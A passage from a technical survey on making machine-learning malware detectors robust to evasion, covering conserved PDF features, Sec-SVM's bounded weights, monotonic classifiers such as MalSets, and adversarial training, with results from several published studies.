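Accuracy falls only slightly, but there are ten times as many false alarms. Raising the threshold can't fix this, because the malware and the forms get the same score. Retraining on attacked files with all five features wouldn't help either, since fully altered malware has the same vector as the 36 forms with a title. The defender would need a new feature that separates the two groups.

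Tong and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with real files. A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features withstood every attack in their main test, but it missed 11% of unaltered malware at a false-positive rate of 4%.

### Repairing a simplified attack model

Conserved features were more useful as a limit on simulated attacks than as a complete feature set. Many defenses retrain a classifier on attacked samples, which are much easier to generate by editing feature vectors than by editing files. The simulated attacker lowers the malware score while keeping the total change small, but it can do so by deleting the script that carries the attack.

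Tong and colleagues therefore added one rule, which bars the simulated attacker from changing conserved features. The classifier keeps all the other features, and the attacker can still change them.

They tested the retrained detectors with EvadeML, a black-box attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs and uses a sandbox to check that the results are still malicious. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files for which the attack failed.

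| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 16% | 2% |
| Retrained on edited vectors | 62% | 70% |
| Same, with conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Same, with only JavaScript features fixed | 100% | 53% |
| Retrained on EvadeML's own files | 96% | 98% |

The improvement may arise because unrestricted retraining includes many impossible samples. A vector with no script may look just like an ordinary document, yet it carries a malicious label in training. This would also explain why unrestricted retraining markedly reduced Hidost's detection of unaltered malware at false-positive rates below 1%.

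The rule reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. The area under the ROC curve stayed above 99.9% for SL2013 and fell from above 99.9% to about 99.8% for Hidost. Both detectors' performance fell most at very low false-positive rates, so the small change in area understates the loss in operational use.

An expert might have skipped the sandbox tests and fixed only the JavaScript features. That choice worked perfectly for SL2013 but left Hidost open to almost half the attacks. The yes/no version of PDFRate withstood EvadeML without retraining, so its result on that test could not improve.

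Retraining on EvadeML's own files gave only narrow protection, although it did nearly as well in the table. Tong and colleagues also tried MalGAN, an attack that uses a neural network to choose features to add. Detectors retrained on EvadeML's files stopped none of MalGAN's samples in most cases, while those retrained with conserved features stopped all of them. MalGAN produced feature vectors rather than PDFs, but a real PDF could contain the features it added.

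### When conserved features fail

A list of conserved features applies only to one file format and to the kinds of attack in the sample. Even JavaScript, seemingly the most obvious requirement of PDF malware, was missing from about 14% of the malicious PDFs in the ordinary test set. The voting rule in the third step can keep a feature on the list even if some of the malware works without it, so the list doesn't show such differences. The method also covers only yes/no features, and Tong and colleagues leave open how to define conserved features for counts and other numbers.

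Testing one feature at a time also misses features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a file contains two independent ways of starting the same script. Deleting either one leaves the malware working, so the test would mark neither as conserved, although the malware needs at least one of them. A combined feature that records whether either is present would be a better choice, much like the word groups in the spam filter.

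Attackers may also find an implementation that the feature extractor doesn't recognize. The reverse mimicry attack hides a malicious script inside a benign document. In some of the resulting files, the script was on a path too rare to be included in the features of SL2013 or Hidost, so neither detector had a feature for the script. The attack got a substantial share of files past classifiers that used only conserved features. Hidost resisted the attack nearly 20% better when it kept its other features and used the conserved ones only to limit retraining.

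Tong and colleagues also built an attack that exploited a flaw in their copy of PDFRate, which failed to recognize alternative encodings of PDF keywords. The classifier that used only conserved features detected none of these attacks. The version that used all the features, retrained with the conserved ones fixed, still stopped 98% of them. An extractor that converts every keyword to one standard form before counting would remove this weakness.

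### Windows programs and ignored header fields

Windows programs have fewer features that an attacker can't change. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) note that an attacker can change almost any static feature by padding the program with useless content. They hand-picked 40 features that are hard to change for an attacker who lacks the source code, such as a buyer of ready-made malware. These include the numbers of sections and imported functions, which are easier to increase than to reduce.

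The researchers ran eight attacks on 200 detected malware samples and measured the share that the classifier still detected under every attack. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, that share was 98.5% for the 40 features and 81.0% for Ember's. The area under the ROC curve was 94.6% for the 40 features and 96.2% for Ember's. Boosted trees gained more robustness from switching to the 40 features, going from 75.0% to 99.0%, but their area under the curve fell from 97.5% to 92.3%.

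An automatic method by Gimenez and colleagues did better still. It compared 1,033 attacked samples with the original programs and dropped every Ember feature whose value an attack had lowered. A random forest trained on the remaining features withstood all the attacks, with an area under the curve of 95.2%. The method classed the byte and string features as fragile. Many of these are proportions, and an attacker can lower the proportion of one byte value by adding other bytes.

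The perfect score depends on the attacks used, which all came from one software package and each had only 60 seconds per sample. An ordinary random forest can also assign a lower maliciousness score when a feature's value rises, so removing the features that attackers can lower doesn't guarantee robustness unless the model is also monotonic.

Some header fields are even easier to change than padding, because Windows ignores them when it loads a program. In *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*, Mosquera altered header fields at random and found that several of the ignored ones substantially affected classifiers trained on Ember's features. One of the most influential fields holds the size of the program's code. Changing it alone did not evade detection, but it made other changes much more effective.

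A sensible rule is to remove any feature from a field the operating system ignores, as PEberus, an entry in one of the evasion competitions, did with header features. A defender can check a field by changing it in a working program. If the program behaves as before but its score changes, the classifier is relying on something an attacker can freely set. Removing the feature may reduce accuracy on unaltered files, since compilers and careless malware authors can leave recognizable values in that field.

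## Spreading the decision over many features in linear detectors

Even with well-chosen features, a model can rely too heavily on a few of them. A linear detector such as Drebin adds up feature weights, so an attacker who knows the weights can see which changes lower the score most. The attacker gains most by adding features with large negative weights, or by removing features with large positive weights if the malware can work without them. Changing only those few features is called sparse evasion.

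Suppose a sample scores 2.0 and the detector flags anything at 0 or above. The attacker can add three features with weights of −1.0, −0.8 and −0.6. The table compares this detector with one trained to keep every weight between −0.2 and 0.2.

| Features added | Score, weights unbounded | Score, weights within ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 (evades) | 1.4 |
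| 10 | | 0.0 (still flagged) |
| 11 | | −0.2 (evades) |

In general, if no weight is lower than −c, then *k* additions lower the score by at most k·c, and evasion takes more than f(x)/c additions. The example slightly overstates the defense's benefit because it assumes the malware starts with a score of 2.0 under both models. A limit on positive weights also limits how high malware can score. If each suspicious feature adds at most 0.2, a sample needs at least ten of them to reach 2.0.

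### Evening out the weights of spam filters

Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter had this weakness because it put very large weights on some words. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained a classifier to withstand the loss of any *K* features from each sample. In spam filtering, a feature is lost when the spammer drops or disguises a word.

Their method builds on the hinge loss, the penalty that a support vector machine (SVM) minimizes in training. With y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate mail, the penalty for a message is:

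max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

This is zero once the score is at least 1 on the correct side. Globerson and Roweis add a term *s*, the combined contribution of the *K* features that help most to classify the message correctly:

max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + s)

For example, filters A and B both give a spam message a score of 2.2, based on three words. The words contribute 1.6, 0.3 and 0.3 in filter A, and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 in filter B. The ordinary penalty is zero for both. With K = 1, removing the strongest word lowers filter A's score to 0.6, for a penalty of 0.4. Filter B's score falls to 1.4, which brings no penalty, so training favors filter B. The same calculation on legitimate mail discourages large negative weights, which good-word attacks exploit.

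Globerson and Roweis ran an artificial test with 20 features, one of them much more informative than the rest, and deleted that feature from a growing share of the test samples. The error of an ordinary SVM rose, while their classifier's error stayed roughly constant. But the number of variables in training grows with the number of samples times the number of features, and they considered the method feasible for about a thousand of each. Training on 30,000 apps with 10,000 features would involve hundreds of millions of variables.

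Averaging takes much less computation. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) looked for simple ways to make weights more even. Demontis and colleagues take from this work a version that trains many linear classifiers, each on a random subset of the samples and features, and averages their outputs. A strong feature's average weight falls because some of the classifiers are trained without it and have to rely on others. An average of linear classifiers is itself linear, so it runs as fast as a single classifier. *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010) argues for such methods on the grounds that a feature's importance in the training data may be a poor guide to its importance after an attacker has adapted.

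### Sec-SVM

Averaging makes weights more even but sets no limit on any of them. Demontis and colleagues put the limit into training itself. Sec-SVM looks for the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimize:

½ Σ w<sub>k</sub>² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y<sub>i</sub>·f(x<sub>i</sub>))

subject to l<sub>k</sub> ≤ w<sub>k</sub> ≤ u<sub>k</sub> for every feature *k*

The first sum runs over the features and keeps the weights small overall. The second adds up the hinge losses of the training apps, with y = +1 for malware and y = −1 for benign apps. *C* sets the balance between the two sums. The score f(x) is the sum of the weights of the app's features plus *b*, and the model flags an app if its score is 0 or above. Without the bounds, this would be an ordinary SVM.

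The lower bound l<sub>k</sub> is negative and limits how much the attacker can lower the score by adding feature *k*. The upper bound u<sub>k</sub> is positive and limits how much the attacker can lower the score by removing or hiding that feature. A defender could allow larger weights on features that are harder to change, but Demontis and colleagues used the same bounds for all features because they consider it very difficult to tell which are harder to manipulate.

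The bounds on the weights have an effect only because the hinge loss fixes the scale of the scores. Otherwise, training could satisfy any bound by dividing all the weights and the constant by the same positive number, which would leave every decision unchanged. The hinge loss penalizes scores that fall short of 1 on the correct side, so a model with small weights has to use more features to reach 1.

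Training adjusts the weights using small random batches of apps. After each adjustment, it resets any weight that has crossed a bound to that bound. This adds little computation, which matters for a detector trained on tens of thousands of apps.

Limiting the largest weight also has a theoretical justification. An attacker who flips *K* yes/no features can lower the score by at most *K* times the largest absolute weight. The ordinary SVM penalty, the sum of squared weights, is better suited to an attacker who changes every feature slightly. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016) argues that the right penalty for a linear classifier depends on the kind of evasion, and supports this with tests on spam and PDF malware. It also reports that penalizing one type of error more than the other can improve security further.

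The drawback is that the model depends on many features, some of them redundant. Tighter bounds push more weights to their limits. Drebin explains each verdict by listing the features with the largest weights, and an analyst learns less from that list when hundreds of features have nearly the same weight.

### Results on Android malware

Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones. In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 randomly chosen apps, set aside another 30,000 for attackers who had to build a substitute model, and tested on the rest. They kept the 10,000 features whose frequency differed most between malware and benign apps. Because the splits were random, these tests don't account for changes in malware over time.

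They compared Sec-SVM with an ordinary SVM and with an average of 50 SVMs, each trained on 80% of the samples and half the features. To set Sec-SVM's bounds, they tried upper limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and lower limits of −0.1, −0.5 and −1. They chose the pair with the highest total of ordinary detection plus 0.01 times detection under simulated attack, so the chosen bounds favor performance on unaltered malware.

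The averaged SVM did best on unaltered malware, detecting more than 96% of it at a 1% false-positive rate. The ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM were slightly behind. A version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, which an attacker can't easily remove, did significantly worse.

The ranking changed when the simulated attacker knew the model completely. The attacker had to change 15 features to cut Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60%, but only two to do the same to the ordinary SVM. Demontis and colleagues call this a roughly tenfold improvement, although the ratio is 7.5. Sec-SVM also held up better than the averaged SVM. Robustness increased as the largest weight decreased, from an average of about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM to 1 in the averaged SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

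Sec-SVM also changed which features were worth attacking. Its tuning had set a larger limit on positive weights than on negative ones, so the attacker gained more by removing features typical of malware than by adding benign ones. The attacker often targeted a call that looks up the phone's network operator, which appeared in 46% of the malware. The simulated attacker edited feature vectors and could delete any feature that came from the code, even one the malware needed. The figure of 15 changes may therefore understate the work needed to make a functioning app.

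Sec-SVM's advantage was smaller against the commercial code-scrambling tool. It performed about as well as the averaged SVM, and the ordinary SVM usually detected somewhat less. Detection stayed high overall because the tool leaves the manifest mostly intact and doesn't rename Android's own functions, so many of Drebin's features remain. The test was also easier because some of the roughly 1,500 malicious apps it was based on were in the collection that supplied the training data.

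### Even explanations as a sign of robustness

Nonlinear models have no single list of weights. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) instead examined explanations of individual decisions, which assign each feature a share of the responsibility for the score. They tested whether classifiers whose explanations spread responsibility more evenly across features were harder to evade by adding a few features. They compared linear and nonlinear SVMs, logistic and ridge classifiers, and Sec-SVM on two collections of apps.

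The simplest kind of explanation, the gradient, measures how fast the score changes with each feature. Its evenness was not a reliable guide to robustness, but the evenness of two other kinds correlated strongly with robustness. One multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so features the app lacks get no share. The other, integrated gradients, accumulates the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

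This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that the evenness of a linear model's weights had almost no correlation with the number of changes needed to evade it. A linear model's gradient is its list of weights, which is the same for every app and includes thousands of features a given app lacks. An explanation weighted by the app's own features leaves those out. Melis and colleagues computed explanations for malware after manipulation, so features the attacker had added also counted.

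A developer could use such a measure to choose between candidate models, but it can't replace an attack test. Melis and colleagues studied only sparse attacks, and an even explanation is little help in predicting what happens when an attacker can add a hundred pieces of code.

### What a larger budget buys

Herzog and colleagues ran that test on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They retrained the detectors every month with 400 newly labeled apps and set Sec-SVM's bounds at ±0.5. Each attacker could add up to 100 fragments of benign code to an app. The table shows the attack success rates for Drebin's ordinary SVM and for Sec-SVM.

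| How the attacker chose fragments | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| At random, knowing nothing about the features | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| At random, from those that add a feature the model uses | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| At random, keeping only those that lowered the score | 100% | 100% |
| By a search guided by queries | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| With full knowledge of the model | 100% | 100% |

Sec-SVM did clearly better only against the guided search. Without an attack, its F1 was 0.269, lower than Drebin's 0.305.

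The results for random fragments are perhaps the most surprising, since an attacker who chooses at random can't target the largest weights in either model. Evenly spread weights probably help this attacker in one respect, because they make more of the benign features worth adding. Demontis and colleagues point out that if all weights had the same size, an attacker would do just as well changing features at random as choosing them.

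These results are consistent with the earlier ones because the budgets are so different. In the first study, bounded weights raised the number of changes from 2 to 15, far fewer than 100 fragments can supply. With a lower bound of −0.5, adding 100 features can reduce the score by up to 50 points. If the upper bound is 0.5 and the constant is zero, an app would need at least 100 suspicious features, all at the maximum weight, to offset that.

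Most apps contain fewer of the model's features than that. The median app in Herzog and colleagues' data contains 199 strings, and the model's 10,000 features cover a median of 28% of an app's strings in the training year. That suggests a typical app has around 55 usable features, only some of them suspicious. The calculation is a worst case for the defender, since many added features will have weights much less negative than −0.5, but it shows that the bounds leave little margin at this budget.

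Counting features can also exaggerate the attacker's work, because one transplanted fragment may change several of them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), which introduced the white-box attack that Herzog and colleagues used, found that Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features than an ordinary SVM did. But the changes to the apps themselves differed little between the two, and every app the attack produced evaded detection.

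Sec-SVM may still have made the attacker add more fragments in the newer test. The success rates measure only whether an app evaded detection within the limit of 100 fragments, and the attacker could stop as soon as it did. Herzog and colleagues calculated the effects of adding fragments from features recorded for each one in advance, and they describe 100 fragments as a high-dose stress test. An app with that much foreign code might attract attention for other reasons.

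Bounded weights are therefore most useful when something else limits how many features an attacker can change. Demontis and colleagues rely on such a limit, arguing that an attacker who changes many features is likely to break the app or leave traces. A defender can strengthen the limit by sending unusually padded apps for dynamic analysis. Retraining on attacked malware helped only a little. When Herzog and colleagues included altered apps in the monthly training data, the white-box attacker still evaded Sec-SVM 86% to 90% of the time, and Sec-SVM's F1 was below 0.06.

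The size of the budget would stop mattering for additions if the lower bound on every weight were zero.

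## Monotonic classifiers, whose score cannot fall when features are added

If a linear detector has no negative weights, adding a string to an app can raise the app's score or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Decision trees and neural networks can have the same property. A classifier is monotonic if its maliciousness score never falls when a feature is added or increased. Writing x ≤ x′ to mean that no feature is larger in x than in x′, the definition is:

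if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

The proof that additive attacks fail takes two lines:

1. An additive attack turns a detected sample x into some x′ with x ≤ x′, so f(x′) ≥ f(x).
2. The classifier detected x, so f(x) ≥ t. Therefore f(x′) ≥ t, and the classifier detects x′ too.

The proof holds for any attack budget and any level of attacker knowledge, so it covers an attacker who has the model's weights and adds a million features.

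### Enforcing the constraint

Logistic regression adds up weighted features, as Drebin does, and converts the total into a probability. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues made it monotonic by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. If the features are never negative either, the weighted sum can't fall below zero, so the model needs a negative constant *b* to label anything benign. It flags a file when the weighted sum reaches |b|. Features typical of benign files end up with weights near zero, so they barely affect a new file's score, though they can still influence where training puts the threshold.

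For boosted trees, the constraint applies to each tree. Suppose a tree first splits on whether a program uses a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program's contents. Training picks a dividing value, say 0.3. Every result on the "no" side must be at most 0.3 and every result on the "yes" side at least 0.3, regardless of later splits. Adding this feature therefore can't lower the tree's output, and a sum of such trees is monotonic too. XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, has this constraint built in.

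A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and usually replaces negative totals with zero after each sum. This replacement never reverses the order of two values, so the network is monotonic if every weight is zero or positive.

Constraining only the output layer is not enough to make a neural network monotonic, because an added feature can still lower a value in an earlier layer. Herzog and colleagues constrained only the output layer of DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features, and the white-box attacker still evaded it every time.

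*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) also tested penalizing negative weights in training instead of forbidding them. The penalty lets the model keep useful evidence that a file is benign, but an attacker may be able to exploit any negative weight that remains. The paper's network with negative weights forbidden missed 6.29% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.75%.

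### Proportions, averages and raw bytes

The proof also requires that adding content to a file never lowers a feature's value. Absolute counts meet this condition, but relative frequencies can fall. Suppose 500 of a program's 10,000 bytes have a value common in malware. If the attacker appends 10,000 bytes with other values, the count stays at 500 while the proportion falls from 5% to 2.5%. A monotonic model that uses the proportion may give the file a lower score.

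Gimenez and colleagues tested monotonic boosted trees on Ember's features, which include many proportions. The trees detected 73.5% of the malware under all eight attacks, slightly less than ordinary trees did. Their area under the ROC curve was 92.7%, almost five points lower than for ordinary trees, so the constraint reduced accuracy without making the model more robust.

On 40 hand-picked features that suit a monotonic model, the monotonic trees withstood every attack, but their area under the curve was only 76.2%, 16 points below that of ordinary trees. The ordinary trees were almost as robust, although only the monotonic trees' robustness is proven.

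An average, like a proportion, can fall when features are added. *Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) is a Windows malware detector that represents a program as a graph of functions calling one another. It counts selected system calls and strings in each function, passes the counts through a network with non-negative weights, and averages the results over all functions. The paper describes the model as theoretically robust to injected code. That follows if the attacker only adds calls and strings to existing functions and the graph stays the same, but adding many nearly empty functions could lower the average.

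Monotonicity is even harder to guarantee for raw bytes, because a byte with the value 200 doesn't represent more of anything than one with the value 100. MalConv represents each byte as eight learned numbers and fills the unused space after a short file with a special padding value. Appended bytes therefore replace padding, and non-negative weights in the later layers don't guarantee that the score won't fall as a result.

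Fleshman and colleagues trained a non-negative MalConv and a model based on short byte sequences on 2 million files. Their white-box attacker appended bytes to an unused part of each program until adding more made no difference. Evasion fell to almost 0% for malware, and to 0% in a separate test on spam. But Kargarnovin and colleagues cite three later studies in which appended content still evaded the non-negative MalConv, so the early result for this model reflects the attacks used and does not prove robustness.

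### The cost on Windows programs

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) give the clearest measurement of how much monotonicity lowers the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. They used 1.1 million Windows programs scanned between 2011 and 2014 by VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. They labeled a program malicious if at least four products flagged it.

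They started with about 200,000 yes/no features in 13 categories, drawn from static analysis and from running the program. For each category, they asked which changes an attacker could easily make without risking breaking the malware. They dropped five categories, including network addresses and header metadata, because an attacker could change them too easily or they didn't fit the monotonic model. About 100,000 features remained, several of which they had to redesign before using.

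| Information | Cheap change for the attacker | Monotonic feature |
|---|---|---|
| Imported libraries | Add a library, or load the same one in a different way | 1 if the program loads the library in any way |
| Digital signature | Remove a signature | 1 if a given trusted company has *not* signed the program |
| Packer | Start using a packer, or switch to another | 1 if the program uses any packer |
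| Number of files opened | Open more files | A separate 1 for each power of two that the number reaches |

A monotonic model can use some evidence that a file is benign, such as Microsoft's signature. An attacker can remove the signature but can't forge it, so its absence can safely raise the score.

Incer and colleagues tested at five dates, each time training on 500,000 earlier scans and testing on the next 40,000. An ordinary boosted-tree classifier with all the features detected 74.6% of malware on average, at a false-positive rate of 0.9%. The monotonic one detected 61.9% at 1.0%. The paper's abstract gives the loss as "approximately 13%", meaning percentage points, which is a 17% loss relative to the ordinary classifier. The loss ranged from about 8 percentage points at one date to 20 at another.

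Incer and colleagues did not test an ordinary classifier on the reduced feature set, so the 13 points combine the effects of the constraint and of losing half the features. They also ran no attacks and relied on the proof instead, so the security of their classifier depends on whether they judged correctly what attackers can change.

They also found that flagging a program when either the ordinary or the monotonic classifier flags it avoids most of the loss. Both classifiers need stricter thresholds because their false alarms add up. Across the five dates, the combination detected an average of 75.2% at a false-positive rate of about 1%, roughly the same as the ordinary classifier alone. Within the combination, the monotonic classifier detected 56.0%, and an attacker limited to the easy changes can't make those programs evade detection, but the remaining detections have little protection.

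This is a better choice than the monotonic classifier alone for a defender who expects only some malware authors to adapt, because it gives up about 6 points of guaranteed detection and gains 13 points on unaltered malware. Monotonic models have since been used in practice, for example in Microsoft's antivirus software.

### Rewriting any robust classifier as a monotonic one

A classifier is robust to a set of allowed changes if none of them can turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. Gimenez and colleagues proved that, for any such classifier, there is a way to process its features so that a monotonic classifier on the new features gives the same verdicts.

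For example, the only new feature could be the robust classifier's own verdict, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. No allowed change can lower it from 1 to 0, so the feature is monotonic, and so is a classifier that repeats it. Suitable features therefore exist for any robust classifier, but a developer who doesn't yet have one still has to find those features.

ERDALT tries to learn features that attacks can't decrease, using examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace one function call with an equivalent one. The count of the original call falls by 1 and the count of the new call rises by 1, so the first count isn't monotonic. The sum of the two counts doesn't change, so a monotonic classifier can safely use it.

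ERDALT finds such combinations in three steps:

1. Subtract each original program's feature vector from that of its attacked version. The result is the effect of the attack, such as (−1, +1).
2. Train a first layer that forms weighted sums of the features, with a penalty whenever an attack lowers one of the sums.
3. Feed the sums into a monotonic network, and train both parts together to separate malware from benign files.

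If the first layer passes this test for every possible change, a series of changes can't lower its output either, because their effects add up, so the monotonic network can't lower the score. The proof assumes that an attacker can produce only finitely many effects and that training includes them all. When features are proportions, the effect of adding a string depends on the size of the file, so a finite set of examples can't cover every effect. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust rather than certified.

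They trained the model on Ember features, with the same attacked samples they had used to select features automatically. The last column shows the share of malware the model still detected under all eight attacks.

| Neural network | Area under ROC curve | Still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Learned sums only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Monotonic layers only | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT (both) | 93.0% | 96.0% |
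| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |

The monotonic layers helped only after the learned sums had dealt with the fragile features. ERDALT improved on the ordinary network in both columns. The paper's simpler method, a random forest restricted to features that no attack had lowered, did better still in this test, even though ERDALT can keep more of the byte and string features by combining them.

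### How MalSets works

Monotonic models lose accuracy because they ignore most evidence that a file is benign. Suppose a malicious app contains two of the strings a model uses as features, and a benign app contains those two plus 50 others. A monotonic model must score the benign app at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the benign app.

This problem is more likely when the model uses few strings. Herzog and colleagues found it in 32% of Android malware when the model used a fixed vocabulary of 10,000 strings, 14% when it used 100,000 and 3% when it used all strings. A fixed vocabulary also misses new strings, and 85% of the distinct strings in their test period had not appeared in the training year.

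Their detector, MalSets, has no fixed vocabulary. It processes an app in four steps:

1. A general text encoder turns each Drebin string into 3,072 numbers that reflect its wording. The encoder can process strings it has never seen, and training on malware doesn't change it.
2. A small neural network reduces each string's numbers to 200. It processes every string separately.
3. Max pooling keeps the highest value in each of the 200 positions across all the app's strings.
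4. The head, a final layer, multiplies the 200 maxima by non-negative weights and adds them up.

For an app with the set of strings *S*, the score is:

f(S) = b + Σ w<sub>j</sub> · max φ<sub>j</sub>(s), with every w<sub>j</sub> ≥ 0

The sum is over the 200 positions, and each maximum is over the strings *s* in *S*. The network assigns the number φ<sub>j</sub>(s) to string *s* in position *j*.

Only the head needs the constraint, as an invented example with two positions shows. An app has two strings with the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), so its maxima are (0.9, 0.3). The attacker adds a string with the values (0.1, 0.8), which changes the maxima to (0.9, 0.8).

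| | Maxima | Score with head weights 2 and −1 | Score with head weights 2 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | (0.9, 0.3) | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| After the attack | (0.9, 0.8) | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Adding a string can't change the values of the existing strings, because the small network processes each string separately. Each maximum can therefore only rise or stay the same, and a rise lowers the score only if the head has a negative weight. The small network can use negative weights freely, which lets it learn more complicated patterns than a fully constrained network.

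In DeepDrebin, by contrast, the first layer sums the contributions of all the strings, so a negative contribution can cancel evidence that an app is malicious before that evidence reaches the head.

### The Android benchmark

Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets in the same benchmark as Sec-SVM, with the same five attackers and monthly retraining. The benchmark contains 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malware. They trained on apps from 2021, used the next six months for tuning, and reported results for the remaining 30 months. Each month, they labeled the 400 apps for which the detector's predictions were least certain.

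The table compares each kind of model with its monotonic version. The first two columns give F1 without an attack, and the last gives the white-box attack success rate against the unconstrained version.

| Model | Unconstrained F1 | Monotonic F1 | Attack success, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin's linear model | 0.305 | 0.236 | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 0.381 | 0.239 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin | 0.375 | 0.131 | 100% |
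| MalSets design, 10,000 strings | 0.429 | 0.350 | 97.1% |
| MalSets, all strings | 0.481 | 0.384 | 96.5% |

No attacker evaded any of the monotonic models, as expected from the proof. The constraint reduced F1 by 20% for MalSets, 37% for boosted trees and 65% for DeepDrebin. Monotonic MalSets still had a higher F1, at 0.384, than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison, almost all of which had no such protection.

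The open vocabulary in MalSets contributed less to F1 than the design suggests. When Herzog and colleagues gave the monotonic max-pooling model a fixed vocabulary of 100,000 strings and no text encoder, its F1 was 0.405, slightly higher than that of MalSets. MalSets had more reliable confidence scores, which matter if analysts review the uncertain cases. Boosted trees reached an F1 of 0.282 with the same 100,000 strings, so most of the advantage over them seems to come from processing each string separately and taking maxima.

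The text encoder dates from 2024, so it could have given the model information about the test period. This is unlikely to explain the results, because three encoders older than the dataset performed about as well in the unconstrained version.

F1 is a poor guide to how MalSets would perform at the low false-positive rate an automatic blocker needs. If 10% of apps are malware, an F1 of 0.384 could mean 25% detection at a false-positive rate of about 0.6%, or 60% detection at about 17%. The 13-point loss Incer and colleagues measured at about 1% false positives therefore isn't directly comparable to the loss of 0.097 in F1 for MalSets.

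### Retraining on attacked apps

A fairer comparison for a monotonic model is an ordinary model retrained on the attacks. Herzog and colleagues had the white-box attacker alter every malicious app from January 2022 onward, and they used the altered apps in place of the originals in the monthly retraining. In a harder version, the attacker kept adding code to each app until the detector classified it as benign with such high confidence that it was unlikely to be among the 400 apps chosen for labeling.

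The table gives F1 in each setting. DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, had the highest F1 of the twelve existing detectors without an attack.

| Detector | No attack | Attacked, with retraining | Same, with the attacker also avoiding labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.305 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DRMD | 0.436 | 0.323 | 0.341 |
| MalSets without the constraint | 0.481 | 0.367 | 0.303 |
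| MalSets | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.384 |

Retraining cut the attack success rate against the unconstrained MalSets from 96.5% to 24.5%. The retrained model's F1 under attack was 0.017 below that of the monotonic version, a gap that could be due to chance differences between training runs. The monotonic version had a clear lead only when the attacker also avoided labeling.

For an operator who can retrain every month, the choice is therefore closer than it looks from the attack success rates. The unconstrained model is much better when few malware authors adapt, but the monotonic one is safer when most of them do, and it doesn't depend on attacked samples reaching an analyst in time.

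### Changes outside the guarantee

Monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading samples in the training data. If benign apps in the training set contain strings typical of malware, the model may learn to give those strings little weight. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers had not influenced their training data, and Herzog and colleagues left poisoning to future work.

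Encrypting the whole program, known as packing, also removes features. A static detector can then read mainly the unpacking code, so most of the original strings disappear and the score can fall. Fleshman and colleagues excluded packing from their tests and recommend dynamic analysis for it. Incer and colleagues' features offer some protection because they record libraries loaded at runtime and flag any packer as suspicious.

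Attackers can also remove or rewrite the features that give malware away. In MalSets, disguising the string with the highest value in a position lowers the maximum there to the next highest value. Herzog and colleagues consider removing such features without breaking the malware an open problem, but some may be easy to change. The names of files that malware opened or wrote, such as "SAItest.txt", were among the most informative features of Incer and colleagues' monotonic classifier. The researchers had dropped another category of names because malware authors could easily change them. Malware authors could presumably rename these files just as easily, and the proof wouldn't apply because it only covers adding features.

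## Training on functionality-preserving attacks

A monotonic classifier withstands added content by design, but its proof doesn't cover renamed files or rewritten code. Adversarial training can cover any change the defender can simulate. The defender attacks the model during training, labels the resulting samples as malware and trains the model on them. This method usually has no proof of robustness, so its protection depends on how good the simulated attacks are.

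Researchers write the goal as a min-max problem:

min<sub>θ</sub> average over (x, y) of [ max<sub>x′ in Δ(x)</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x′), y) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, and y is the correct label of sample x. L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model's output moves toward the wrong label. Δ(x) is the set of versions of x that an attacker could produce. The inner step searches this set for the version that the current model gets most wrong, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce the loss on that version.

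In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues applied this to Windows programs. Their feature vector had one position for each of 22,761 Windows functions, set to 1 if the program calls that function. The attacker could add calls but not remove them. A program that calls 100 functions therefore has 2<sup>22,661</sup> allowed versions, so the inner step can only be an approximate search. They attacked only the malware, because developers of benign software don't want their programs flagged.

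### One training round

An invented linear model flags any program that scores 0 or above. Functions A and B, typical of malware, have weights of 1.5 and 1.0. Functions C and D, typical of benign software, have weights of −2.0 and −0.5. The constant is −1.0. One malicious program calls A and B.

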